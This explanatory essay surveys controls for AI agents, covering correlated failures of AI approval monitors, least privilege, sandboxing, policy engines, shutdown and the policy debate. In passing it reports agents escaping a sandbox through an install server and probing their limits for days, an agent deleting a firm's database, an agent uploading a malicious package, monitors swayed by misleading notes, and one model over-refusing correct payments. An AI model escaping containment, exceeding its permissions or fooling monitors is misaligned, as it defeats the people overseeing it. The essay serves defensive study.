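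*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated nearly all the confident mistakes of a different kind of AI judge. The cause is unclear, though disagreement among the human raters may explain some of the overlap. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) adds that when models share a consistent error, comparing their answers reveals no contradiction. When two reviewers agree that an email is safe, their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it seems.

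Missing or false context may matter more than the choice of model. In *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, Zanolini (2026) tested monitors that approve or block an agent's payments. Each of four small models filled three separate roles, and in each role it saw only one source: the supplier's invoice, the company's own record of the supplier, or the supplier's website. When one of these sources was false, fraud got past the monitors that read it and almost never past the others. Whether two monitors ran on the same model did not help predict whether they would fail together.

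Zanolini then compared ways of combining the twelve verdicts. One rule approved a payment only if monitors reading at least two different sources approved it. This rule blocked 0.9% of correct payments, while the best vote-counting rule blocked 7.4%. Both approved about 0.1% of frauds. Most of the correct payments in this test came with text meant to get them blocked, so neither blocking rate is an estimate for ordinary business.

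The two-source rule failed its planned worst-case test. One misleading note caused ten of the twelve monitors to flag correct payments, and the other two both relied on the same source, the invoice. Adding a simple program that compared each payment with the company's record solved the problem, because no wording can affect the program's result. But payments are unusually easy to check this way. For example, the company has no second record that shows whether a customer's complaint is fair.

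Checks also fail together when none of them covers an activity, as several of OpenAI's did in July.

A firm may therefore gain more from adding a mediocre check that fails differently from its first than from adding a good one that fails in the same way. If the first reviewer misses 10% of bad emails, an independent check that misses 30% cuts the share missed by both to 3%. A second reviewer that misses the same emails as the first leaves it at 10%. Dung and Mai recommend similar priorities for research. Limiting what an agent can do is useful partly because it doesn't depend on anyone recognising a bad action.

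### Narrow access for a short time

Least privilege means giving an agent only the access it needs. The companion report on agents in the Singapore Consensus, from Casper and Mindermann and their contributors, argues that this access should change as the agent's task changes. When the small firm's assistant opens a ticket, for example, software could issue it a credential that lets it read one customer's record and expires after ten minutes. A credential that leaked into the assistant's notes or was stolen would soon stop working. Google Cloud ties an agent's credentials to a trusted computing environment, so stolen credentials don't work elsewhere.

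A credential's expiry time limits later misuse, but the credential also needs a narrow scope to limit what the agent can do immediately. PocketOS lost its database in nine seconds, so a credential that expired after ten minutes but could still delete storage would not have prevented the loss.

Some kinds of access are also dangerous in combination. Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), guidance from an industry group of leading AI developers, describes what some practitioners call the "lethal trifecta", in which an agent can reach private data, reads material from untrusted sources, and can communicate with the outside. The firm's assistant meets all three conditions because it reads the customer database and strangers' emails and can send email. The firm could remove the third by letting the assistant write only to addresses already in the customer database,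 but the assistant would then need help to answer new customers.

Agents that delegate work need a further rule. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) proposes that an agent receiving work should have only the permissions that everyone in the chain of delegation shares. Under this rule, an assistant that can't issue refunds couldn't get a billing agent to issue one, but it could still persuade an employee by email to do so.

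The main drawback of limiting an agent's power is inconvenience. The Frontier Model Forum notes that granting permissions for one task and then revoking them works poorly for recurring jobs, such as updating a calendar from an inbox every day. People who tire of granting permissions repeatedly may grant broad access instead. In its guidance for OpenClaw, which Casper and Mindermann quote, Huawei Cloud warns deployers "not to grant permissions with a single click to save time".

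### Isolation, reversal and separate backups

Isolation limits what an agent can reach even if it writes its own code. A sandbox has to restrict both files and the network, because an agent with unrestricted file access may be able to change the system files that control network access, and one with unrestricted network access can send out whatever it is allowed to read. According to Casper and Mindermann, OpenAI's Codex has network access turned off by default and can edit files only in its workspace.

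Some useful work requires connecting the sandbox to the outside, and agents can escape through that connection. In July, the agents escaped through the server they used to install software. A sandbox therefore needs a second barrier around any service that connects it to the outside, and developers need to test that service as part of the sandbox.

Making actions reversible reduces the harm from mistakes that get past the other controls. A system can delay deletions for two days, as Railway now does, and hold outgoing emails for ten minutes. Backups should be in a separate account whose credentials the agent can't reach. If the firm backs up its live database every night and tests that it can restore the backups, it will lose at most a day's records if the database is deleted.

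These measures take storage and time, and some people won't want their deleted data kept. They also work only if someone notices the mistake soon enough. A two-day delay would not help with a problem like the Medicare breach, which OpenAI took weeks to discover. A firm also can't undo a leak once a stranger has read its customer list, so it has to prevent leaks.

### An engine outside the agent

Tallam's design also includes a policy engine that takes an agent's earlier steps into account, like the one Kaptein and colleagues propose. Besides allowing, blocking or pausing an action, it can narrow the agent's permissions, change the request, wait for a condition or reverse an earlier action. In Tallam's tests, the engine's core made decisions in millionths of a second, but Tallam leaves a full trial with a live agent to later work.

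An engine is useful only if agents can't bypass it. In *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026), the engine signs a permit for each exact action, and tools refuse any request without a valid permit. If the engine fails or someone switches the agent off, the engine issues no new permits and actions stop.

Fatmi measured a prototype on one computer. The median decision took 2.24 milliseconds, which would add only about two seconds to a run of 1,000 actions. All 10,000 attempts to call a tool directly failed. When Fatmi sent the same request a million times, the action never ran twice. That could keep an agent from repeating a payment after a reset.

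Fatmi reports 99.93% "coverage" in normal operation, a measure of how completely the engine prevented actions from running without a permit. By that definition, about seven in 10,000 attempts ran without one. Fatmi attributes the gap to faults and malformed requests that the test deliberately included, but it is still hard to reconcile with the description of the system as "non-bypassable". Fatmi works for the lab that develops Faramesh, so an outside test would be useful.

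Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026) describe a similar system in *Agentao*. It separates a model's proposals from the software that authorises them, and it records each decision for later review. They say it provides no formal safety guarantees. Their paper and Tallam's show how to build such controls, but neither measures how much harm the controls would prevent in real use.

### Authority that depends on current evidence

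*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) proposes linking each of an agent's permissions to the evidence that justifies it. If that evidence is no longer valid or no longer applies to the agent's current situation, software reduces the agent's authority. New evidence can restore that authority, up to a limit the principal has set.

Because agents can change after release, the small firm might let the assistant issue refunds without approval only if its current model has passed a test. When the developer announces a new model, every refund would need approval until the assistant passes a new test.

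Shajari also deals with actions that are waiting to run. Suppose an agent gets approval for a trade while version 41 of its authority is in force, and the trade goes into a queue. The market then becomes much more volatile than it was in the agent's tests, so software lowers the agent's trading limit and issues version 42. A final check rejects the queued trade because its approval belongs to version 41. The agent has to ask again under the new limit.

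So far, Shajari has tested this only with simulated trading. The approach also requires someone to list what each permission depends on. A change that nobody listed, such as an unannounced model update, won't reduce the agent's authority. If the list is too broad, harmless changes will keep interrupting useful work.

### Stopping a run

Casper and Mindermann recommend ways to stop a single task, a session or a whole system, using controls the agent can't change. Ending the agent's process meets this standard, but sending it a message asking it to stop doesn't.

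Ending one process may not stop an agent that has started other programs, scheduled later jobs or given work to another agent. A complete stop also has to cancel those jobs and revoke credentials. In Fatmi's test, the engine refused or postponed all 200 actions proposed after a timeout or a shutdown command. This is good evidence that the engine works, but the test didn't cover whether a firm can find every copy of a working agent.

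Stopping an agent also has drawbacks. If the firm ends a run halfway through a batch of refunds, only some customers will have received their money. A record of completed payments lets the firm issue the remaining refunds without paying anyone twice.

### What these limits can't do

All of these controls depend on the systems around the agent. An engine can check an action only if the software has a hook, a point where it passes the action to the engine before running it. One forgotten tool, a credential with the wrong scope or a flaw in the sandbox can make the controls fail even if their design is sound. A firm should test these parts by trying to get around them, and test them again when it adds a tool.

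These controls also don't judge whether an action is wise. Fatmi's system doesn't check whether the agent's intent is correct, and Tallam says the proposed architecture governs actions rather than the model's behaviour. Similarly, if a fraudster takes over an employee's account and requests a payment that matches every record, Zanolini's payment checks will all approve it.

### What public bodies and industry groups advise

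Much of the official advice is similar. Casper and Mindermann's companion report sets out ten principles for agents, including least privilege, traceable identity, auditable records, testing before deployment, the ability to interrupt a run, and human oversight. It calls least privilege one of the clearest areas of emerging consensus. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority asks developers to limit each agent's tools. China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology goes further and tells deployers not to let agents use administrator privileges. In the United States, NIST suggests varying the level of trust with how an organisation uses its agent.

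The companion report also recommends that developers tie permissions to the current task, deployers decide which actions need fresh approval, and cloud companies provide isolated environments. If an agent keeps running after the user who authorised it has logged out, the organisation needs a policy on whether the agent's credentials expire, transfer or need approval again. This matters most for persistent agents, which may still be working after that user has left the firm.

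The Frontier Model Forum recommends setting fixed limits outside the model's reasoning and supplementing them with less certain checks, such as attack detectors. It also advises asking a person to confirm high-stakes or irreversible actions, but warns that this may create only an illusion of oversight if people click through the requests.

This agreement is a good reason to take least privilege seriously, but it doesn't show how well least privilege works. Casper and Mindermann call the companion report's findings exploratory and note that the advice on least privilege is not yet enforceable regulation. They also say practices for groups of agents are less mature than those for single agents.

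### Whether to train or restrict the model first

People who accept that the four controls are inadequate still disagree about what to improve first. Some argue that developers should concentrate on training models to behave well, because good behavior helps whichever route an agent takes, including routes nobody thought to block, and guides the choices that permission rules leave open.

Zanolini's experiment provides some of the best evidence for this view. Small models often obeyed misleading notes attached to payments, but Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon ignored the same notes in all but one case. Opus also made no wrong decisions in 640 trials with text that another strong model, DeepSeek-V3.2, wrote specifically to mislead it. The experiment covers only the attacks Zanolini tried, but it suggests models can become much harder to manipulate.

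The strongest reply comes from the same experiment, in which all three models approved the fraud when their source contained false payment details. A well-behaved model can still do harm if its information is false. Caution can also cause errors. Opus refused 30% of correct payments when the evidence contained an apparent sign of tampering, while the other two models refused none. A developer also can't easily confirm that training has worked if its models recognise tests.

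Others would prioritise enforcement outside the model. The Frontier Model Forum notes that the same malicious instruction may do little damage if the agent has narrow permissions but cause a serious leak if it has broad access. It cites CaMeL, a system that turns the user's request into restricted code and tracks where each piece of data came from, so text from a stranger's email can't change the commands even if the model doesn't recognise it as malicious. This is a firmer guarantee than a detector offers, and such limits don't weaken as a conversation grows longer.

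But when a capable agent keeps looking for a way around its limits, as the July agents did for days, every flaw in those limits becomes more dangerous. Enforcement also can't improve the choices an agent makes within its permissions, and most of its useful choices are made there. Enforcement is still the better place to start for a firm that buys its model, because the firm can remove a permission but can't retrain the model. A developer can do both, and probably needs to.

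### Strengthening institutions and resilience

A third group thinks the debate focuses too much on models. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a research organisation in November to study how society can adapt to AI, and called resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. They expect AI to be transformative but think its effects will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on how quickly capabilities improve. Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, similarly compared AI with electricity and the internet.

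They argue that highly capable models will continue to be widely available, so some people will run them without good safeguards. Potential victims therefore need defences that work regardless of who runs the agent. The incidents of 2026 support this. Hugging Face detected and cut off its attackers before OpenAI knew its own agents were responsible, and PyPI automatically removed the malicious package that Claude Mythos 5 had uploaded.

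The Singapore Consensus also made societal resilience one of its four main research areas in 2026, because incidents had shown that prevention was not enough. It notes that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, which suggests that companies need stronger incentives to use them. Gekker and colleagues ranked sharing incident information second among AI security priorities, one place above permission frameworks for agents. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that AI is spreading through US critical infrastructure faster than people can guard against the risks.

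The main objection is that institutions may not improve in time. Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* argues that AI capabilities are advancing far faster than the institutions meant to govern them. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* makes a similar criticism of Anthropic's chief executive. Amodei wants to begin with transparency laws and add stricter rules later, but he also expects powerful AI within a year or two, which leaves governments little time.

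Kapoor and colleagues take the possibility of very fast progress seriously but doubt the usual forecasts. In their first tests of open-ended research by AI agents, expert reviewers clearly rejected the agents' papers. This is useful evidence about those agents, but the result may not hold for long because AI is improving so quickly. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the tests regularly. Resilience also works better for some harms than others. For example, it can restore a company's systems but can't make leaked medical records private again.

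### Withholding powers or slowing development

The remaining position is that people should not give agents certain powers, or should develop AI more slowly, until safeguards improve. Dung and Mai argue that if safety techniques tend to fail together, the risk of a catastrophe is much higher than the number of techniques suggests, so developers should be more cautious in building and deploying potentially catastrophic systems. The July incident also supports this position, since a company with exceptional resources lost control of agents it was only testing.

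People who disagree about much else support withholding particular powers from agents. Kapoor's *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (2025) is a joint essay that looks for agreement between his outlook and *AI 2027*, a scenario of extremely rapid AI progress. It recommends that AI not control critical systems autonomously, and argues that safety can't depend on training alone.

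Kapoor and colleagues make the strongest argument against a broader slowdown. They accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, but argue that preserving the status quo as an end in itself impedes progress. Their example is resistance to self-driving cars, which they say are safer than human drivers. They also criticise people who focus on slowing improvements in AI for giving too little attention to the other things that determine its effects. A slowdown would do little about agents that companies already use, such as the one that caused PocketOS to lose its database.

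According to Noema, the US government ordered Anthropic in June to stop foreign nationals from using its two most capable models, and Anthropic disabled the models for everyone within hours. This weakens the claim that governments can't act in time, but it also shows that a restriction can affect many more people than intended.

Withholding a specific power from an agent is easier to justify than slowing AI development in general, because a firm can compare the harm prevented with the work lost. A general slowdown could reduce risks that no single firm can control, but competing companies and countries would have to take part, and everyone would wait longer for the benefits of AI.
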